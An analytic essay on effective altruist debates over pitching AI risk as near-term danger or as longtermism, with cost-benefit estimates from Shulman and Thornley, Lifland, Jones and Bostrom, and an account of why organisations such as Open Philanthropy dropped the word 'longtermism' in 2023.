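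His other, more serious objection is that dying young is unlikely, even on the essay's assumptions, and the few people who do will mostly die of things that kill the young. A similar calculation would make buses look far more dangerous than Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason for a young man to worry more about buses. The 41% would be a sensible guide only for someone who valued every year until 2052 equally and every later year at nothing. Over a whole lifetime, AI could account for no more than about 8% of deaths.

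The author largely accepted this and agreed that self-interest was a poor reason to work on AI safety, because one person can barely change the risk. But the author replied that an early death takes away more years of life than a late one, and that the statistic was meant to make the danger feel real. Citing the 3.7%, about one chance in 27, would have been a more honest way to do this, because a reader can easily mistake the 41% for the chance of being killed by AI.

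Both numbers depend heavily on when AGI arrives. The table keeps the 5.3% for other causes and changes the other inputs. The second row moves all of Cotra's 2020 dates 21 years later, which puts her median at 2073 and leaves a 10% chance of AGI by 2052. The third row uses her 2022 update, which raises that chance to roughly 60%. The last row combines the 2022 update with the author's own guess that AGI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe.

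| Assumptions | AGI by 2052 | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Death from AI by 2052 | AI's share of early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's | 47% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 41% |
| Every date 21 years later | 10% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 13% |
| Cotra's 2022 dates | 60% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 47% |
| Cotra's 2022 dates, greater danger | 60% | 25% | 15% | 74% |

With the later dates, the risk from AI falls by almost four-fifths, and another cause could well be more likely to kill the author. With the earlier dates, it rises only a little, because nearly half the probability in the original forecast already fell before 2052. In that case, the larger disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be. The author also thought AGI would be more dangerous if it came soon, because researchers would have less time to prepare, but the essay ignored this effect and used 7.9% for every year.

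### MacAskill's defence of "longtermism"

People who talked to newcomers disagreed about whether longtermism or near-term risk was the better pitch. Under Alexander's post, one commenter said that many university students had serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy but none about trying to prevent billions of deaths this century. Another found it much easier to interest people in longtermism than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. This commenter thought the near-term pitch replaced a philosophical argument with a factual one that could be just as hard to win.

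MacAskill, who was then promoting longtermism in his book *What We Owe the Future*, replied to Alexander that nobody should try to settle this by reasoning alone. He cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with effective altruists. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done best as names for the danger, well ahead of "existential risk". When people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten threats, AI came last, although MacAskill considered this weak evidence. He had also seen many people dismiss AI risk as a doomsday cult or a preoccupation of the technology industry. Since he and most specialists thought AI was by far the largest existential risk, anyone who led with extinction would soon have to talk about AI, the least popular part of the subject.

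The tests supported Alexander on "existential risk" more than on longtermism. Of the three messages that did best, one was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". The other two were about danger, with one calling for preparation for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, and the other warning that "your children or grandchildren" could well face a disaster. Alexander had appealed to much the same fear. None of the messages was about AI, so the tests could not show whether his version would have worked.

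MacAskill's deeper argument was that advocates should promote their goals instead of the means that currently serve them. If campaigners for animals tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, which is healthier but kills far more animals. He saw three ways in which the same thing could happen with extinction:

- People recruited only to prevent extinction might overlook other ways to ruin the future, such as using well-behaved AI to make bad values permanent.
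- People who learned how powerful AI could be, but cared only about their own generation, might decide that the benefits were worth the risk and try to speed it up.
- If AI progress slowed considerably over the next ten years, the recruits would drift away, and the advocates who had warned them would get a bad reputation.

The second danger is hard to address in a pitch that appeals to self-interest. A 60-year-old who expects AI to cure ageing may reasonably want it sooner, even at some risk of extinction, whereas someone who counts future generations has a strong reason to wait until it is safer. The third danger depends on what advocates say. Alexander quoted a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Reaching 2031 without it would not prove that figure wrong, but people who remembered only that AI was about to kill them would feel misled.

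MacAskill said that global catastrophic risk would be enormously important even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, and he wanted advocates to try promoting both this idea and longtermism to see which caught on. He leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed and he was more confident that it was true, but he acknowledged that someone more confident that AI would soon transform the world could use the same reasoning to lead with AI.

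One commenter who replied to him made the same point as AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, that converts to longtermism still have to be convinced about AI. The commenter added that putting longtermism first may drive away people who agree about AI but not about philosophy. This seems right for recruiting AI safety researchers, which the commenter had in mind, but MacAskill also wanted to reach people who might work on problems nobody had yet identified. Nanda had worried about this too, and admitted that a movement built on his pitch might fail to notice the next important cause.

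### What later tests found

More than two years later, *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reported three pilot studies that bear more directly on the dispute. One asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked various terms, descriptions of the ideas, or both. Longtermism did poorly in every version, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well. The unpopularity of strong longtermism cannot explain the result, because the description called the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time", which is the weaker view that MacAskill preferred to promote.

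In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated named ideas and causes, with a description of each, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Idea or cause | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. This is good evidence against using "longtermism" to introduce AI safety to the public, and it contradicts MacAskill's guess that weak longtermism appealed to people more than existential risk did. AI had come last in the earlier question about government preparation but was joint first in this one. The two questions were too different to show that opinion had changed, although ChatGPT had appeared in between.

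The studies give much less support to telling people that they are about to die. "AI safety" is a mild phrase, and nobody tested it against Alexander's warning. The remaining study came closer by having half of about 1,400 Americans read about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the other half about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Across the study's eight causes, people generally liked the more alarming or radical wording less, though the size of the difference varied by cause. A frightening message might still be better at getting people to act, even if they like it less. Rethink Priorities called the results preliminary and planned to measure behaviour, such as signing up for a mailing list.

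Guesses about public opinion were also unreliable. On the prediction site Manifold, people bet on six of the comparisons before seeing the results, and the favourite lost in four. For example, they gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating AI safety in Britain. Alexander and MacAskill had both relied partly on such guesses.

### From a lifetime to a decade

Later advocates talked about shorter periods. In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, Herd (2024) argued that most people barely care about what might happen even 20 years from now. If that is true, Alexander's appeal to a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 was already too distant for many readers. In Herd's experience, people who said AGI would not kill anyone often meant that it would not arrive in their lifetimes. He advised advocates to address the date first, and to say only that some experts expected AGI soon and others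 later, so it might well come soon. When a reader noted the resemblance to Alexander's post, Herd agreed that the argument was the same but thought it was now more urgent, because many people's timelines had shortened dramatically in the two years since.

Herd's evidence came mostly from conversations, but it fits Hinton's remark that he cared much more about events in his children's lifetime than about later ones. Another reader suggested that people ignore the distant future because they can't see how their choices affect it. Herd agreed that this was part of the problem, and a difficult part for AI, because serious people disagreed about whether to slow development or speed up defensive technologies.

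*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, written by a philosopher in 2026, argues that humanity will eventually build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It holds that nobody can be confident this is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it happening within five years. It adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards, and concludes that such a credible near-term risk warrants urgent research and precautions.

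This premise is even weaker than Nanda's, because the 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, whereas his was the chance that AI causes extinction. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and then a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction in that period would be 0.1%, or eight million expected deaths. That would justify a good deal of research but would not by itself justify halting AI development. The philosopher deliberately left open which precautions to take.

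A reader of Alexander's post pointed out in 2022 that many people treat a 1% risk as zero. Someone who taught introductory courses on effective altruism later addressed this by converting probabilities into average deaths per year. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a century is equivalent to about seven million deaths a year, or about 17 times the toll of malaria. A 1% chance is equivalent to about 700,000. The conversion makes the scale easier to grasp, but it also makes a single uncertain event sound like a steady, well-measured loss.

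The main critic in the comments on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* rejected even the 1%. He argued that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, and that language models were not evidence that this decade was different, because they could not identify and efficiently learn the abilities they lacked. He added that AI risk was no longer neglected and that nobody could do useful research on a technology that did not exist. The philosopher replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could be close. This is a strong answer to the claim that the chance must be far below 1%, but it doesn't show that any particular research would help.

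Another commenter objected that no outcome could test such a small probability. If ten years pass without superintelligence, a person who gave it a 2% chance and a person who gave it a 0.002% chance can both say they were right. The same objection applies to any single forecast of an unlikely event. Advocates of the modest version are therefore largely safe from the embarrassment MacAskill warned about, but the drawback is that critics have no obvious way to prove them wrong.

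Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took the opposite approach in *The Problem*. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also stated flatly that such AI would cause an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrived this decade. That claim gives readers a much stronger reason to act than a 1% chance does, but it will damage MIRI's credibility much more if progress stalls.

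## Does the case for preventing AI catastrophe need concern for future generations?

Nanda, Yglesias and others argued that people don't have to value future generations to want to stop AI from killing everyone. That is surely right, but preventing a catastrophe could be worth doing without being the top priority or worth slowing AI for. Someone who counts only people alive today may accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a voter can think AI safety deserves some public money without thinking it the best use of a donation, and can think both without wanting anyone to slow AI down.

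### What the date changes for people alive now

If only people alive today count, the value of lowering the risk of extinction in a given year is

reduction in risk × people alive today who will still be living × years each has left

A simplified example shows how quickly this falls. Suppose 8 billion people are spread evenly over the ages 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80, so the average person has 40 years left. The last column gives the benefit of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

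| Catastrophe in | People alive today who are still living | Average years left | Total years at stake | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 billion | 35 | 245 billion | 245 million |
| 60 years | 2 billion | 10 | 20 billion | 20 million |

In the simplified population, the same cut in risk is worth about twelve times as much to people alive today if the danger is ten years away rather than sixty. The real population is younger and will probably live longer, so the true difference is likely to be smaller. If everyone had the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, the years of life at stake would fall only from about 250 billion to 71 billion over the same range. Cotra's 2022 revision, which brought her median forward by a decade, raises the stakes for the living by about 40% in the simplified population.

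In the later catastrophe, in 2086, 6 billion of the 8 billion victims would be people born after today. The narrow view gives them no weight because it counts only people alive now, although the catastrophe would presumably harm someone born in 2040 too. A looser person-affecting view counts everyone who will exist regardless of what people do now, which makes the two catastrophes about equally bad. Shorter timelines therefore make the most difference to people who hold the narrow view.

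### Would a government pay for it?

Governments already put a price on small risks to life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and the low end of its range was about $7 million.

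Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They relied mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

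Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85% a decade. At that rate, each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then proposed a ten-year programme that included vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the programme's cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley considered more reasonable, the benefit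 was over 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defended it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Thornley later conceded, in a discussion of the forum post *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, that any such calculation has to be "a little vibes-based".

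The programme is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, and AI safety research probably achieves it if it helps at all.

A near date for catastrophe also matters here because governments discount future benefits. If the $1.27 trillion benefit came in sixty years instead of ten, it would be worth about $22 billion today at a 7% discount rate and about $216 billion at 3%, without adjusting for rising incomes. The $400 billion programme would fail the cost-benefit test at either rate.

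The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He valued a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified without placing any value on future generations. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison is good evidence that people will pay a lot to avoid dying, but people knew that staying at home would slow the virus, whereas nobody knows how much the same spending would reduce AI risk.

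### Does the longtermist argument prove too much?

Shulman and Thornley had another reason for leaving future generations out of their case. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. It might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley concluded that democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument.

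Ord replied that believing people matter equally whenever they live doesn't commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they are born does. A moral theory can limit what people must give up, and especially what a government may force them to give up. He also thought extinction could be especially bad for reasons unrelated to the size of the future population, such as a duty not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. His own proposals in *The Precipice* (2020) were modest. He suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

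Thornley answered that he and Shulman had meant only the best-known argument, which starts from the huge number of good lives the future might contain. He accepted that other longtermist arguments do not lead to extreme demands, but said a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Ord seems right that longtermists can reject extreme demands without contradicting themselves. Thornley's reply is also fair, since a finance ministry needs a more definite cut-off than "somewhat more than at present".

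The disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory. Shulman and Thornley expected ordinary cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk as a strong longtermist policy would, because both would justify the most effective measures, and further measures would remove less risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and monitoring could halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding monitoring after laboratories are safer would remove only 0.25.

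### Is it the best use of a donation?

A program can pass a US government test without being the best way to save lives, because $7 million spent on health in a poor country can save far more than one person. In 2022 Lifland compared AI risk with other causes effective altruists might support, counting only the lives of people alive today.

He started from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed thirty years of spending, or $3 billion. He took the 1% as a share of Ord's 10% risk, which makes it 0.1 percentage points:

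$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 0.001) = $375 per life saved

| Work | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The global health figure came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works from years of research, while most of the others were rough guesses that Lifland thought could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. He therefore treated all the causes as about equally good and did not conclude that work on AI risk was twelve times better than work on malaria. He suspected that ranking AI risk far above the alternatives required caring about future people.

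One reader pointed out that the calculation assumes all 8 billion people alive today will still be alive when the catastrophe comes. Over a century, people born later gradually replace them, and those who remain have fewer years to lose. The simplified population above can be used to correct for this. The table gives the cost of saving one year of a present person's life with Lifland's $3 billion, and varies the spending's effect on the risk tenfold in each direction.

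| Risk removed by $3 billion | Catastrophe in 10 years | Catastrophe in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $1.20 | $15 |
| 0.1 points (Lifland) | $12 | $150 |
| 0.01 points | $120 | $1,500 |

Global health work costs about $75 per year of life if it saves a small child who then lives another 60 years. On Lifland's assumption, AI safety therefore buys more years of life per dollar if the danger is ten years away, but fewer if it is sixty years away. If AI safety spending is a tenth as effective as he assumed, global health is the better buy at both dates.

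Readers gave Lifland good reasons to expect a lower figure. One thought the first billion dollars would do much more than later billions, and that donors would probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, so returns on an extra donation might be 10 to 100 times lower. Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy's health portfolio, and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser also doubted that AI risk was as easy to reduce as 80,000 Hours had estimated. Lifland replied that the easy gains might not come first in such a young field, where it was unclear whether most past work had done more good than harm.

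The same dispute came up under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, which argued that people can consider existential risk a top priority without being longtermists. Thornley answered that, on the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, saving one person alive today by reducing existential risk costs about $9,000, which would save about two people from malaria. Another reader objected that a $26 billion research effort, as large as the Manhattan Project, would need to reduce the risk by only one percentage point to save lives at $325 each. Both sums are correct, but they differ by a factor of almost 30 because they rest on different guesses about how much the money would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

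The animal welfare figure is even less certain. It depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and one reader who gave chickens more weight thought campaigns for them were 10,000 times as effective as the best health charities. But a farmed chicken lives between 40 days and two years, so most of the birds that benefit from a new law haven't hatched when someone donates. A person who strictly counts only those already alive should ignore these birds as well as future people. Some readers said that extinction would end factory farming, so preventing extinction could look bad to someone who counts animals but leaves out the distant future.

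Alexander thought comparisons like these missed the point, because an ordinary person choosing between stopping the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not calculate years of life. He is probably right about how people decide, and his reply defends the near-term pitch well, but it doesn't show a foundation that AI safety is the best use of its next million dollars. Lifland answered that people asked to devote their careers to the problem deserve to hear the real reasons for prioritizing it.

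The ranking also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% instead of Ord's 10%, Lifland's $375 becomes $3,750, and AI risk drops from first to fourth in his comparison, just ahead of global health. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point about longtermism, noting that doubts about AI risk may make work on poverty, health and climate change more attractive by comparison.

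### The last 1% of humanity

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known illustration of what the present-people calculation leaves out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and humanity might then continue for a very long time.

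If only living people count, Parfit was wrong to think that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the added deaths matter about a hundredth as much. Surveys suggest that many people start from something like this view but do not hold it firmly. Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

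The difference affects what a funder should support. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Preventing such a war is therefore much more urgent for someone counting present lives than for someone trying to prevent extinction. The reverse is true of refuges, because a bunker from which a few thousand people could restart civilisation would save almost nobody alive today. Such a bunker fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but Shulman and Thornley thought governments could still build some if citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. A contribution of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

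Leaving out future people would change the choice of measures less for AI, because many people in the field expect a hostile AI to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. It would mainly make AI safety less important relative to other causes. Ranking AI safety first again might not require strong longtermism. The reader who raised diminishing returns thought that putting existential risk first probably required valuing all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. That is far less weight than they get in the best-known argument, which counts trillions of future lives, but still more than many people would accept.

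### Could existing people prefer the risk?

The calculations so far include only AI's dangers. But if AI also cured ageing, existing people would gain a great deal, and concern for them alone could become a reason to develop it sooner. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, developed this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive now. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

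His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, he supposed, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

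(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

A smaller benefit lowers the acceptable risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It also falls if people value later years less. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, his formulas give 40 ordinary years a value of about 18 and 1,400 years a value of about 33. The acceptable risk is then about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing distant years of life as much as near ones.

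Never launching is also an unrealistic alternative, so Bostrom then asked how long people should wait while researchers make the system safer. People die during a delay, so waiting is worthwhile only while it removes enough risk to make up for those deaths. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in his basic timing model, without discounting, is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

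However, his model of death overstates the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With 0.8%, the best moment under the same formula comes when the risk is about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the delay grows from eight months to roughly a decade, without any change in moral views.

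Bostrom's later models allow that safety research may go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of them, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He added that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable ones, since they have less to lose by taking the risk and less time to wait.

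In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left future generations for another paper and said that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. He warned that a pause done badly could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban. He added that people would have time to wait much longer if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

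In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complained that the caveats worked as a "deniability clause", letting Bostrom publish a case for rushing without having to defend it. Häggström thought Bostrom had mistaken what existing people want, and that most would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in 2030. He also objected that Bostrom never mentioned consent, and argued that nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

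Other readers found cases that the simplest model handles badly. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of people who die. One reader therefore imagined a launch that kills 97% of humanity and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, slightly better than 40, so the launch comes out ahead in the model, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable. Another reader pointed out that the model omits the possibility that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

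Bostrom replied that he considered the narrow view one reasonable part of a more complicated ethical view, not the whole truth, and that philosophers learn something by working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics agreed that governments don't weigh all generations equally, but cited policies on climate and nuclear waste as evidence that governments care somewhat about the future. Existing people can also want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation that counts only their years of life omits this wish.

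Economists have found similar trade-offs when the benefit of AI is wealth instead of longer life. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the tolerable risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If its value falls quickly, even very fast growth justifies almost no risk, because a rich person gains little from more money and has a good life to lose. The tolerable risk is much larger if the value falls slowly. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended an earlier model by Jones and found that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without advanced AI. Longer life is a stronger reason to accept the risk than greater wealth, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way as extra consumption.

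Someone who doubts that AI will soon cure ageing can support slowing AI development out of concern for living people alone. For someone who expects the cure, the case for slowing down depends heavily on how much future generations count. At the current death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. If AI would otherwise have saved them all, and only present people count, the pause would have to reduce extinction risk by nearly 8 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Someone who values future generations at 100 times the present one would accept the same pause for a reduction of less than a tenth of a point.

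## Why did organisations drop the word "longtermism"?

In the summer of 2022, prominent effective altruists expected longtermism to become a popular idea. By the end of 2023, the movement's largest funder had removed the word from its programme names, and the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Both organisations kept funding much the same work. In the intervening months, a fraud scandal had ruined one of longtermism's richest backers and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. People inside the movement disagreed about why the language had changed.

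### A bestseller and a bankruptcy

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* went on sale on 16 August 2022 and became a New York Times bestseller. He argued that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that people today can make their lives better by preventing permanent catastrophes or improving the values civilisation carries forward. A Guardian reviewer called the book the most inspiring he had ever read on ethical living, while a Wall Street Journal reviewer thought MacAskill owed his readers an apology.

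Five days before MacAskill's book appeared, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, launched the Longtermism Fund. Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* that longtermism would become "significantly more mainstream", partly because of the book, and they wanted to give the new supporters somewhere to donate. They hoped the fund might eventually follow the path of GiveWell, which was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The older Long-Term Future Fund had similar aims but served donors who already knew a lot about effective altruism. The new fund was for everyone else, so its founders evidently thought in August 2022 that "longtermism" was a good word to put in front of the public.

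Longtermists also expected a lot of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His foundation had started a Future Fund in February 2022 "to improve humanity's long-term prospects", with MacAskill on its small team. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion.

FTX collapsed in the second week of November 2022, and Bankman-Fried reportedly lost about 95% of his wealth (Daily Nous, *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)*, 2022). The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and MacAskill was one of the five people who signed the resignation letter (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*). In *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Reynolds (2022) quotes them as "devastated"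 about the grants they had promised. The fund had by then made grants worth around $100 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

Longtermists had been counting on far more than that. Alexander Berger, by then the head of Open Philanthropy, later wrote that his organisation had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), he estimated that losing the fund had more than halved the money he could expect for preventing global catastrophes. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty days after the fund's team resigned.

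### The new names

The main changes all came in 2023:

| Organisation | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (whole portfolio) | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Open Philanthropy (one team) | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| Giving What We Can (cause area) | Safeguarding the long-term future | Reducing global catastrophic risks |
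| Longview Philanthropy (fund) | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |

Open Philanthropy records the team's old name on its website. It describes global catastrophic risks as those that "could endanger billions of people", without specifying when the danger might come or whose lives are the reason for preventing it.

Giving What We Can explains on its page *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that it changed the page's title to fit the causes and charities it had come to recommend. It told the Longtermism Fund's donors of the fund's new name on 28 November 2023. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) assured them that the fund's grantmaking had not materially changed.

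### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team in the second row of the table. In July 2022 she wrote a memo for retreat attendees, and in June 2023 she published it with light edits as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023). The views in it were her own, not her employer's. She agreed with Nanda and Alexander that advocates should lead with the danger, but was especially interested in recruiting people whose motives had nothing to do with effective altruism.

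Most of Zabel's colleagues had discovered effective altruism first, then longtermism, then the risks from AI, and they tended to introduce newcomers to these ideas in the same order. She asked them to imagine waking up with no memory of how they had arrived at their views, and then hearing that an existential catastrophe might be close. She doubted that they would choose to teach people moral philosophy before warning them.

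Zabel thought the older approach had made more sense when the dangers seemed less likely to arrive soon, because a person then needed unusual moral views to prioritise them. By 2022 AI was visibly better, and more people with good credentials were worried about it. Covid-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to take seriously and shown how badly respected institutions could handle a crisis. Zabel thought the word "longtermism" now suggested far-off concerns, which was "pretty misleading if we're worried about imminent transformative tech". When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note that AI progress had become a stronger reason than the others.

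The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that few of the people she knew working full-time on AI and biosecurity risks had come because of existential risk alone, and a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. But effective altruists had done much of the recruiting, mostly with their own ideas, which weakens this evidence. Zabel wanted people to experiment with other messages.

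Her proposal was also more modest than the renamings that followed. She explicitly rejected the claim that people should stop using the terms "effective altruism" and "longtermism", which she thought were useful but somewhat overused. She wanted only a medium-sized share of outreach to move away from them for a few years. One reader still worried about tying recruitment to the movement's current conclusions. The reader argued that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had told people only that some charities were very effective, without the principles behind that advice, the movement might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. The reader added that it was worth disagreeing in public because people who want grants have an incentive not to contradict a funder.

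The memo was written in July 2022, before the FTX scandal, so the idea did not begin with the scandal. At the time, the Future Fund was still giving money away and MacAskill's book had not come out yet. But the memo can't show why Open Philanthropy acted on the idea only in 2023, after the scandal.

### Why 2023?

In a footnote to his review of 2023, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's new portfolio name reflected the view that "AI risk and biorisk aren't only 'long-term' issues", since both could threaten many people's lives in the near future.

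This is a good reason for the change, but it was already known, so something else must have made the change seem worthwhile by 2023. Cotra's 2020 forecast had put transformative AI within the lifetimes of most of her colleagues, and an engineered pandemic could have happened in any year. In 2021, Open Philanthropy stopped calling its other work "near-termist" but kept AI and biosecurity under "longtermism".

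Shorter timelines were part of the reason, at least for Zabel. In November 2023 she wrote that further movement towards shorter timelines had moved her "substantially" in favour of "GCR" (global catastrophic risk). Berger also wrote that the rapid advances of the previous two years had led him to expect AI to change more than he had thought, although some of his colleagues had expected such breakthroughs and were less surprised.

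However, shorter timelines don't explain why Zabel's team also dropped "Effective Altruism" from its name, since that term makes no claim about when AGI will arrive. One explanation, from her memo, is that she wanted recruits who had no interest in the movement. Another possible explanation is the scandal. Berger wrote in the same review that he wanted "a little more independence from a community and brand" that his organisation could not control. He also regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an Oxford conference venue that critics could mock as a castle for effective altruists, because the grant had damaged the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. He didn't give any of this as a reason for the new names, but he was clearly thinking about reputation when he described them.

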